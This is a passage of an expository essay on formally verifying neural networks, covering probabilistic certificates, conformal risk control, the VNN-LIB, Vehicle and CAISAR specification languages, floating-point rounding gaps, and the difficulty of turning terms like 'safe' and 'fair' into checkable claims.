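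Both inequalities can be very cautious, as the paper's own illustration shows. An input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference between the models lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. How often is the difference within 0.5 of zero? Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of at least 0.139, and Bernstein's at least 0.236. In this case, the linear functions give a much better answer directly:

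- The upper function is at most 0.43, so the difference never exceeds 0.5.
- The lower function is at least −0.5 whenever 0.09x ≥ −0.05, which means x ≥ −5/9.
- The interval from −5/9 to 1 has length 14/9, out of a total of 2, so the probability is at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

The direct calculation is easy with one input, but with hundreds of inputs it involves volumes in hundreds of dimensions. Using a general inequality then takes much less work.

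In tests on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert narrowed down the share of agreeing inputs more than PROVEN did, especially for small tolerances. On a three-layer digit classifier, with changes to 15 pixels and γ = 99.99%, it certified an input radius of 0.032, compared with PROVEN's 0.021. The most useful comparison is between "all" and "nearly all". For a network that classifies small photographs, the researchers pruned between 1% and 15% and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary:

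| Pruned | Tolerance ε | Radius for all inputs | Radius for 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19% |

Allowing one input in 10,000 to fail increases the radius by between 9% and 20%. The paper's discussion gives the smallest increase as 15.7%, which doesn't match its own results for 1% pruning. The most heavily pruned network also has a larger tolerance than the one with 5% pruning, so the radii don't show that it is more faithful.

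A pass proportion doesn't show which patients the model fails. A clinic might accept a 0.01% failure rate if the failures were scattered at random. But those failures could also be every infant with one rare condition, and the model would still satisfy the claim.

### Estimating the share from tests

SimCert derives its proportion from the weights. For most large models, people have to estimate it from tests, which can miss rare differences. For example, f never sets off the alert for doses above 3.05 ml, but the copy g does for measurements above about 1.955, a stretch of length 1/22 at the top of the range. If a tester draws measurements evenly at random from 0 to 2, only g sets off the alert on 1 in 44 of them. The probability that 100 such tests all miss this difference is (43/44)¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

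A test run with no failures can still put an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that fails on 1% of inputs would pass 300 tests in a row only about 4.9% of the time, so 300 passes support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a pass rate of 99.99% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 passes and no failures.

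The pass proportion is the share of inputs that pass, while the confidence describes the testing procedure. The two dosing models agree about the alert on 97.7% of evenly spread measurements, and only a change to the models or their inputs can alter that share. The 95% confidence means that a model that fails on 1% of inputs or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. More tests can raise the confidence or lower the 1% limit. *SimCert* calls γ a "confidence level", although γ is a share of inputs and the method draws no sample. A classifier's softmax confidence is a third quantity, which applies to a single answer.

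The calculation also requires the tester to draw the inputs independently from the population the claim covers, and to use them only once. An engineer who repairs the model after each failure and repeats the same 300 tests will eventually see 300 passes. Those passes show that the engineer fixed the known failures, but they don't establish the 1% limit.

### Adjusting a system to meet a risk limit

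The methods so far check a claim about a fixed model. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name that instead adjusts a setting of the system until a limit on the average loss holds. The method extends *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability.

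Suppose a model scores patients by how urgently a doctor should see them, and a doctor reviews everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off means more reviews and never more missed patients. The hospital has records of n past patients who needed a review and wants to miss at most a share α of such patients in future. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the rule as choosing the least cautious setting at which the average loss over n + 1 cases is certain to be below α. The additional case is the next patient. Since nobody knows yet whether the system will miss that patient, the rule assumes that it will. If m is the number of past patients that a cut-off would have missed, the condition is:

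(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past patients and a limit of 1%, the hospital can use the highest cut-off that would have missed at most nine of them. With 99 past patients, it can't accept any misses. With 50, the left-hand side is about 2% even with no misses, so the hospital has to review everyone or collect more records.

The guarantee holds on average over both the past patients and the next one, so a hospital with an unlucky set of records might choose a cut-off that misses 1.5%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) gives a procedure that limits the risk with a stated probability, which is a stronger assurance for a single hospital. The original method also needs a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, but Angelopoulos extends it to losses without this property.

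None of this requires a good model. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that in conformal prediction, a poor model produces larger sets of answers, but the guarantee still holds. If the hospital's model scored patients at random, it would have to send about 99% of all patients to a doctor to miss only 1% of the urgent ones. A claim about the miss rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of patients doctors have to review.

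### Shifted and adversarial inputs

Sampling bounds and conformal methods both assume that future inputs come from the same population as the sample. For conformal methods, the exact condition is *exchangeability*, meaning that past and future cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. Suppose the cut-off misses 0.5% of urgent adults and 5.5% of urgent children. If 10% of urgent patients are children, the overall miss rate is 1%. If the hospital takes over a children's clinic and that share rises to 50%, the miss rate rises to 3%, even with the same model and cut-off.

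One remedy is to weight the old records so that they resemble the new population. Each child would count 5 times (0.5/0.1) and each adult about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). This makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 records weighted this way carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger samples, and that capping the weights reduces variability but generally introduces bias. If the old records contain no children, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

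The hospital also has to know the weights. Counting children is easy, but a change of camera or writing style affects thousands of numbers at once. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes the weights are given when it proves its result for shifted data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), practical use of these methods has been held back because such quantities are hard to work out, particularly for inputs with many dimensions. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes no claim about shifted data and reports results on a shifted set of images only as a stress test. If nobody can measure the shift in advance, the hospital can watch for its effects instead. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proposes checking continuously whether the risk has exceeded its limit, which requires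 finding out afterwards which patients the system missed.

Claims about all inputs are much less sensitive to shift. The proof that f stays between 0 and 3 ml holds for any mixture of patients whose measurements stay between 0 and 2. A claim about a share of inputs can become false when the mixture changes, even if it was proved for the original mixture. The models f and g disagree about the alert on 1 in 44 measurements when the measurements are evenly spread, but they disagree about the alert for half of the patients in an intensive care unit where half have readings above 1.955.

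An attacker can cause the most extreme shift, because the attacker chooses the inputs. If a model fails on one input in 10,000 and the attacker can find such an input, the attacker can make the model fail every time. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports that changes to an input too small to see can drastically reduce how often the set of answers contains the right one. Robust versions of conformal prediction enlarge the sets so that the guarantee holds for every change up to a given size.

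*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also offers a way to keep the smaller sets and calculate how far the guarantee can fall under attack, for every input radius at once. The calculation is efficient for networks with a known limit on how fast their output can change, such as the 2 ml per unit of f. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the records that set the cut-off, and found that a suitable attack at this stage keeps the guarantee close to its target over a range of attack strengths. All three approaches need a limit on how far an attacker can move an input, and a nurse who types in another patient's measurement by mistake may move it much further than that limit.

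## Languages for writing claims that a checker can read

A verifier needs both the model and the claim in formats it can read. Usually, an ONNX file contains the network, and a second file contains the claim as a query in a language called VNN-LIB. ONNX describes a network as a graph whose nodes each perform one operation on arrays of numbers. The dosing model f needs only three nodes. The first multiplies x by the weights 1 and 1 and adds the biases 0 and −1, the second applies ReLU, and the third multiplies the two results by 2 and −1 and adds them. The compressed copy g has the same graph, but its last weight is −0.9.

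### The two dosing claims as queries

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the claim that f stays between 0 and 3 ml for measurements from 0 to 2 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 3.0)))
```

A complete file also starts with a line that gives the version of the language. The other lines work as follows:

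- `declare-network` introduces a network called f. The user links this name to an ONNX file when starting the verifier.
- `declare-input` and `declare-output` name the input X and the output Y. The word `real` is their number type, and `[1]` means that each is a list of one number.
- The first two assertions are the precondition. Operators come before the values they apply to, and counting starts at zero, so `(>= X[0] 0.0)` means that the first input is at least 0.
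- The last assertion is the negated postcondition. It describes a forbidden dose, below 0 or above 3.

The verifier searches for an input that satisfies every assertion at once. If there is none, the claim is true.

The claim that f and g differ by at most 0.1 ml needs two networks:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
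  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.1)
            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.1)))
```

Each network has its own input variable, and the first assertion forces the two to be equal. Without that assertion, the verifier could set the input to 0 for f and 2 for g and report a difference of 3.1 ml. VNN-LIB has no absolute value, so the last assertion lists both ways to break the tolerance: f's output is more than 0.1 above g's, or g's is more than 0.1 above f's. The line `isomorphic-to f` declares that the two files contain the same graph, possibly with different weights. A verifier can use this to carry bounds over from one network to the other.

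### What version 2.0 of VNN-LIB repaired

Version 1.0 couldn't express the second query directly because it assumed a single network with one input array and one output array, so users had to merge f and g into one ONNX file first. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the verifier then checks a file that nobody deploys, and that it can't share bounds between copies of the same network. They list three other faults. Version 1.0 had no exact grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It had no number types, so a query didn't specify whether the verifier should account for rounding. It also didn't define exactly what a query means, so nobody could prove that a verifier answers it correctly.

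*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, and a free software library checks queries against it. People make mistakes in such code. For example, Roy and colleagues name a second copy `f-copy`, although their own grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names. A program that follows the grammar would reject the name immediately.

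To express a claim about two runs of one model, the second declaration includes `equal-to f`, which requires both names to refer to the same file. Expressing the monotonicity of f then takes two copies and two main assertions, that the first measurement is at most the second and that the first dose is greater than the second. `isomorphic-to` allows the number types to differ, so it also suits a copy that stores its weights in fewer digits. A small student network whose structure differs from its teacher's needs neither statement.

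A query can also refer to values inside the network. `declare-hidden` names the output of one node in the graph, so an author can write claims about activation patterns, such as "f gives at most 2 ml whenever its second unit is off". The author has to use the node's name from the ONNX file, so the query may need changing if someone exports the network again with different node names. Inputs and outputs don't have this problem, because the verifier matches them by their order.

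Every number in a comparison or calculation must have the same type, so the language rejects even the harmless addition of a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one. An author who wants the verifier to account for rounding writes `float32` instead of `real`.

Defining what a query means was harder, because ONNX has no exact definition. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation covers convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence that doesn't give the formula. A working group has been preparing exact definitions for part of ONNX since 2024, but had not announced a release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any model format has to supply, including its number types and the function that each model computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A query is true of a given set of networks if some inputs satisfy all its assertions. This definition will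 still work when ONNX changes, but it is only as exact as the description of ONNX used with it.

The team also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. Agda checks that the grammar, types and meaning fit together, and other researchers can use the Agda version to prove verifiers correct. These checks can't detect a query that is well formed but wrong. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) lists several such errors in the first version of its own collection of test problems, written in C. Two problems had lost the exponent from a number in the precondition, so no input satisfied it and the claims were vacuous. In two others, the inequality in the postcondition pointed the wrong way.

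### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB queries for image networks are far too long to write by hand. Robustness around an image x₀ takes one line of mathematics:

for all x, |x − x₀| ≤ r implies |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε

Cordeiro and colleagues report that the VNN-LIB version for a small image classifier is a couple of thousand lines long. The language has no syntax for "for every pixel", so an image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 lower and 784 upper limits. Version 2.0 declares the whole image in one line but still needs a limit for each pixel. Each image needs its own query, so 10,000 test images would take more than 15 million lines.

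Vehicle and CAISAR are languages for writing the short version, which a compiler then turns into queries. In Vehicle, the claim about f and g is:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@network
g : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
agree : Bool
agree = forall x .
  0 <= x ! 0 <= 2 =>
  -0.1 <= f x ! 0 - g x ! 0 <= 0.1
```

The first lines declare two functions that each take one number and return one number, and `x ! 0` is the first element of x. The property is close to the mathematical claim, with `forall` for "for all" and `=>` for "implies". The user writes the claim itself, and the compiler negates it. Using x in both networks gives them the same input. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the compiler creates a separate network declaration for each use of a network in the specification and adds the equalities between their inputs. It then removes any copy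 that provably receives the same input as another copy of the same network, because each extra copy can multiply the verifier's work. The compiler translated all ten properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks into 42 queries in about half a second.

CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), it differs from other tools in that its compiler moves parts of the claim into the network. For the agreement claim, it would build a new ONNX graph containing f, g and the subtraction, then use an ordinary verifier to find the range of the graph's output.

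| | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Neural networks | Neural networks, support vector machines and boosted decision trees |
| Linking model files | On the command line | By file path in the specification |
| Datasets | Array files in the .idx format, linked on the command line | CSV tables, read by the specification |
| Several networks | A separate declaration for each | One merged graph |
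| Output | VNN-LIB queries, training objectives, and definitions for Agda | Queries for nine tools, including general logic solvers, and edited ONNX files |

Both languages can apply one robustness claim to every image in a dataset. Vehicle's manual page *Verifying a specification* gives an example in which the user supplies the network, the images, their labels and the input radius as separate command-line arguments. The user can therefore reuse the same specification with a retrained network or a different radius. A CAISAR specification includes the file paths, so a reader can see which model the claim is about.

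Daggitt and colleagues write that a CAISAR specification can contain only one application of one network, but Alberti and colleagues' paper includes specifications with two networks. Merging the networks still has the drawbacks that Roy and colleagues describe. When Alberti and colleagues tried to check whether two networks stayed within 0.125 of each other, every verifier ran out of time.

Both languages also let users write a claim in ordinary units and include the conversion to the network's inputs. In CAISAR, the converted network can be much harder to verify. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten aircraft properties in their usual form but only two with the conversion built in, and ran out of time on the rest. With the conversion, the Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties it had proved in their usual form. It also reported a counterexample to Property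 10 in its usual form, which the standard version of Marabou had proved. Alberti and colleagues suggest that floating-point arithmetic may explain this last conflict, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones. CAISAR makes it easy to run several verifiers on one specification, which is a good way to find such conflicts.

The tutorial for Vehicle shows that things can go wrong even when a specification is readable. It checks the property that "clear of conflict" is not the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Marabou finds a counterexample, which Vehicle reports as a distance, two angles and two speeds. The specification requires the other aircraft's heading to be at least 3.10, but the counterexample has a heading of 3.0999973, which is just outside the precondition, probably because of rounding in the conversion. The tutorial also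 checks the property on one of the three networks for which the original researchers had not claimed it.

The specification's comments give speeds in metres per second and put the aircraft's own speed at 980 or more. That is nearly three times the speed of sound, so the numbers are presumably in feet per second. Vehicle's type checker would catch a reference to a nonexistent sixth input, but it treats metres and feet alike as real numbers, so it can't detect when one is mistaken for the other.

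### From the verified file to the running model

Both dosing queries use the type `real`. Roy and colleagues included this type because many verifiers ignore rounding. An author who chooses it accepts that the result may not hold for the model when it runs.

The number type can change the verdict on the agreement claim for f and g. Suppose the manufacturer stores the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the most common type. The nearest such number to 0.9 is about 0.899999976. If the verifier treats the stored weights as exact real numbers, the models differ by about 0.100000024 at x = 2, so the claim that they differ by at most 0.1 is false.

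On a device that rounds every result to 32 bits, x = 2 is no longer a counterexample, because the copy's dose rounds down to about 3.0999999 and the difference is below 0.1. But the claim still fails at x ≈ 1.99999976, the second 32-bit number below 2, where rounding raises the difference to about 0.10000014. For the same input, a processor that multiplies by 0.9 and subtracts in one step, rounding only once, gets a difference of about 0.0999999.

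None of this matters to a patient, and a tolerance of 0.1001 would avoid the problem. An engineer who sets the tolerance exactly at the largest difference calculated on paper should expect such results. The range claim for f is safer because the weights of f are whole numbers, and rounding to the nearest number can't take a dose of at most 3 above 3.

Rounding can also break a property that seems to follow from the formula. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input takes it just past 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are further apart. The denominator is therefore rounded up and grows by about a third more than the numerator, so the result falls.

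The gap has other causes. Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as a largely manual step that nobody verifies. Functions such as the exponential also give different results in different software libraries, because most programming tools use approximations that don't always round correctly. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. In another study, which included the camera and image processing, the difference was 6%.

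Proofs over real numbers can therefore fail on the running model. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard's algorithm, which searches for floating-point counterexamples to such proofs, and networks by Zombori and colleagues with backdoors that can't be detected if rounding is ignored. Murray's false certificates for image classifiers are further examples. Counterexamples seem to carry over to the running model fairly well. When Manino and colleagues translated two benchmarks from the yearly verification competition into C, they reproduced a violation for 206 of the 208 claims that verifiers had refuted.

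One remedy is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, after establishing the correct answers where they could. Each verifier had 15 minutes per problem. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers to 11% of the problems, incorrect answers to 3%, and no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC, which the researchers help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

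Most of the successes were on single layers and functions. No verifier solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities, although these networks have only two or three layers of 32 to 64 units. The largest network in the set had about 170,000 parameters, compared with 138 million in the 2026 competition for verifiers that mostly ignore rounding. Progress has not been steady. ESBMC's 2025 version answered 231 problems correctly and ten incorrectly, and its 2026 version answered 114 correctly and none incorrectly.

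A manufacturer can also narrow the gap by changing the network to use whole numbers instead of floating-point ones, so that the order of additions no longer affects the result. Cordeiro and colleagues note that such networks can keep their accuracy, usually with 8-bit numbers, but require different verification methods.

### Claims that these languages cannot state

A VNN-LIB query can only test whether an input with certain properties exists, not count such inputs, so it can't express a pass proportion such as "f and g agree on 99% of measurements". Cordeiro and colleagues note that the field would benefit from a language for probabilistic claims. For now, researchers who prove claims about proportions have to build the claim into their own tool, such as *SimCert*.

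These tools also can't check claims that combine "for every" with "there is". A bank might want to promise that for every applicant its model rejects, there is some realistic change in savings that would lead to approval. The verifier would have to search for a rejected applicant for whom every such change fails, and a VNN-LIB query can't contain "every change". Vehicle's compiler stops with an error if a specification nests the two this way, and CAISAR doesn't support such claims directly.

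The only arithmetic operations in VNN-LIB are addition, subtraction and multiplication. A condition on a classifier's confidence therefore has to be written as a condition on how far one class's score exceeds the others, unless the network file includes softmax and the verifier can handle it. Most verifiers can't even handle multiplying two variables.

A query can cover several doses in a row by declaring one copy of the model for each, but it also needs a formula for how the patient's measurement responds to each dose. For aircraft and other physical systems, such formulas are usually differential equations, which VNN-LIB doesn't support. Other tools do, and a separate yearly competition compares them. Alternatively, a Vehicle user can export a proved property of the network to Agda and use it there in a proof about the whole system.

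None of these languages can state "every picture of a dog gets the label 'dog'", because their variables are pixel values and nobody has defined a dog in pixels. With VNN-LIB 2.0, an author could declare a second network that recognises dogs and require the first to give the label "dog" wherever the second gives "dog" a high score. The verifier could check that claim, but it would cover the images that the second network scores highly as dogs rather than all pictures of dogs.

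## Why words such as safe, fair and reliable resist translation

"Safe", "fair" and "reliable" lack agreed definitions, and people often disagree about which cases they describe. "Dog" is easier because people agree on which pictures show one, even though nobody has defined a dog in pixels. Two people who watch the dosing pump give 3.1 ml can agree on the number and still disagree about whether the pump is safe. Guidelines that use these words rarely resolve such disagreements.

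### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The examples of such systems in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. *Article 15*, as published by the Commission's help desk, contains no numbers. An explanatory passage in the Act, available as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties the level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The required level can therefore differ between a CV sorter and a surgical robot, and it can rise as technology improves without any change to the law.

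Some parts of the article are easier to turn into claims than others. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Anyone with the same test cases can check the declared figure. But a manufacturer who truthfully declares 60% has met this requirement, and someone still has to decide whether 60% is appropriate. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Testing the pump alone can't establish that, because it would have to be compared with every other pump that someone could have built. The article also doesn't specify how much those pumps could cost to build.

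"Robustness" has a different scope in the EU AI Act than in much of the research. Researchers often use it for resistance to *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model fail. Article 15 of the Act puts those under cybersecurity and uses robustness for resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A proof that a classifier's answer stays the same when an input changes by at most r could therefore support either requirement, depending on whether r limits sensor noise or an attacker's changes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to connect the legal and technical terms, partly to help the people who write the standards.

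The article does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the supporting standards weren't ready. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows the opening paragraph with the new dates and the old wording, including the word "appropriate". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which is a fair description in the case of that word, and argues that the EU has only bought itself time.

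The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, so a number in a standard could replace the word "appropriate". CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that the Commission asked to write the standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had come out. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so it can't set a limit for a model's outputs. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg data sheet, listed European standards on managing bias and on evaluating computer vision as still in development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project list, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a standard for accuracy. DIN gives the same date for a standard on robustness.

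In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for translation because whoever chooses the numbers also decides how many errors patients, job applicants and borrowers have to accept.

### What practitioners mean by "trustworthy"

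People who build systems don't seem to define trustworthiness more exactly than legislators do. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. They broadly agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does "what it is supposed to do" and nothing else.

This has the form of a specification, but "supposed to" leaves the required behaviour undefined. The last part is the hardest to specify, because nobody can list everything a system should not do. A defence architect gave the example of a system secretly contacting an outside server. An engineer can turn that into a claim by listing the permitted addresses and requiring the system to contact no others, but there is no such list for "gives no unexpected advice". The same architect wanted a slight change in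 the input to produce only a slight change in the output. That is nearly a robustness claim, but it lacks an input radius and an output tolerance.

An architect of driver-assistance software had a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or more than 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. A large fleet could cover the hours faster, but each software release changes the model that the claim is about. The architect plans to collect evidence across four or five releases, and says the field doesn't yet have the methods to support such statements. Someone also has to define what counts as a failure, for example whether braking hard for a shadow does.

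The defence architect's customers, by contrast, accept in principle that a system with variable outputs won't always be right, but they "struggle to define" how much success is enough. Other people in the study used "trustworthy" for properties that no output can show. A banker, for example, wanted a process that people can audit and trace, which is a requirement about records.

The table shows what someone would have to add to four guidelines before a machine could check them. The fourth is a typical requirement for a self-driving car.

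| Guideline | Missing number | Possible exceptions | Whose interests count | Term without a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "appropriate level of accuracy" | Required accuracy | Cases on which experts disagree | Groups that suffer more of the errors | "Appropriate" |
| "As resilient as possible" | Size of fault to withstand | Faults too rare to justify the cost | Users, and whoever pays for backups | "Possible" |
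| Does what it is supposed to and nothing else | Permitted failure rate | Emergencies | Customer, operator or patient | "Supposed to" |
| Recognises every pedestrian | Distance and permitted misses | People hidden behind a van | People on foot, passengers, drivers behind | "Pedestrian" |

### Specifying the car instead of the pedestrian

"Pedestrian" may be the hardest of these terms to write as a formula, even though it seems the most concrete. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, but do not offer one. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child in a dinosaur costume, and exclude a statue and a face on a poster. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that a formal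 specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for tasks that imitate human perception.

They propose specifying the whole system instead. For a car with automatic emergency braking, their rule is:

at all times, if the car is moving, its distance to objects around it is greater than Δ

The rule doesn't mention pedestrians, so nobody has to define "pedestrian". A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check the rule exactly there. On the road, the car has to measure the distance, so the rule also helps determine which sensors the car needs.

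This is an improvement, but the rule still needs interpretation. A cyclist who swerves in front of the car can make it false however well the car brakes. The rule also gives a plastic bag the same weight as a child. A car that never moves satisfies the rule, even if it has stopped on a railway crossing.

The rule also doesn't specify what the recognition network must do. Seshia and colleagues can work backwards from it to the inputs on which a mistake by the network might cause a collision, but they describe the result as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. An engineer who wants to replace only the network still lacks a definition of "pedestrian". And where the network makes the whole decision, as in their example of approving loans, there is no surrounding machine whose physical behaviour could be used to judge that decision.

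### Several meanings, missing numbers and endless exceptions

Some words have several exact meanings, and the guideline doesn't specify which one applies. To some of the practitioners, "reliable" meant that a system gives the same answer to a repeated question. The faulty dosing model h, which gives sicker patients less, is perfectly reliable in this sense. Even if "reliable" means "gives an acceptable dose", a figure of 99.9% could refer to doses or to patients. Suppose a patient receives 240 doses over ten days, and each dose has an independent 0.1% chance of being unacceptable. The chance that all 240 are acceptable is 0.999²⁴⁰, so a pump that is 99.9% reliable per dose is about 79% reliable per patient.

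A model's purpose can also change what a word means. Wing gives the example of a network that recognises cars. On the road, it should give the same answer when a car has a dent in its side, but in a factory's quality control it should detect the dent, so the two uses need different definitions of "robust".

Other guidelines are clear about what to measure but don't set a threshold, and more measurement doesn't always settle what it should be. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two cut-offs for sending patients to a doctor. One misses ten urgent patients a year and causes 1,000 needless reviews. The other misses five and causes 3,000, which is 400 extra reviews for each additional patient found. Better data could make these estimates more precise, but whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on what else the doctors could do with their time and how much the hospital values each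 outcome.

Exceptions cause a different problem because nobody can list them all in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied in 1958 with the case of a working army truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. An author who thinks of the memorial can add an exception for it, but other cases that the author didn't foresee will still arise.

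The dose limit has the same weakness. "Never above 3 ml" may be wrong in an emergency where a larger dose would save the patient's life. Adding "except in an emergency" introduces another term that has no formula, and if that term is too broad, the claim no longer covers the patients who most need protection. A practical solution is to let a doctor override the limit and record the reason. The claim then covers only what the pump does without an override, and a person judges the rest. Vague words in law often have the same function. "Appropriate" leaves the decision to someone who can look at the particular system, which helps a court but doesn't give a verifier a claim to check.

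### Two groups that cannot have equal error rates

Translation can also show that a guideline asks for incompatible things. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to everyone its model flags as likely to default, and the guideline is that the model must treat two groups equally. Each of the following could reasonably count as equal treatment:

- The *precision* is the same in both groups. This is the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default.
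- The *miss rate* is the same. This is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- The *false-positive rate* is the same. This is the share of applicants who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

Suppose the *base rate*, the share of applicants who would default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. For 1,000 applicants from each, the numbers are:

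| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The fourth row follows from the precision. If 80% of flagged applicants would default, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Group B has fewer defaulters, so it has fewer wrong flags, and these are spread over more people who would repay. A reliable applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be refused. For a base rate b, a precision v and a miss rate m, the general relation is:

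false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) · (1 − v)/v · (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups and b differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a precision of 100%, which makes both rates zero, and a model that flags nobody. More training data or a different kind of model won't remove the difference unless it achieves one of these. Wing cites work by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan for the general point that some reasonable notions of fairness are incompatible.

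Someone has to decide which equality to give up, and the consequences can be serious. If the bank lowered group A's false-positive rate to 5% and kept the precision at 0.8, the model could flag only 125 people, 100 of them correctly. It would miss 400 of the 500 defaulters, or 80%. If the bank instead raised group B's false-positive rate to 20% and kept the miss rate at 20%, half of the people the model flagged in group B would not default.

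Even a perfect model would not satisfy everyone. It would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates *demographic parity*, the requirement that each outcome be equally likely in both groups. We may also have good reason to distrust the base rates. If the bank used to offer group A worse loans, those loans may have caused some of the defaults in its records.

A program can check each of these claims and show that they contradict each other for given base rates. This conflict wasn't visible in the original guideline, so trying to formalise the guideline was worthwhile even though it didn't produce a single definition of "equally". Which definition to choose depends on whether wrongly refused applicants, the bank or someone else has the strongest complaint.

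### Claims that a model meets only in letter

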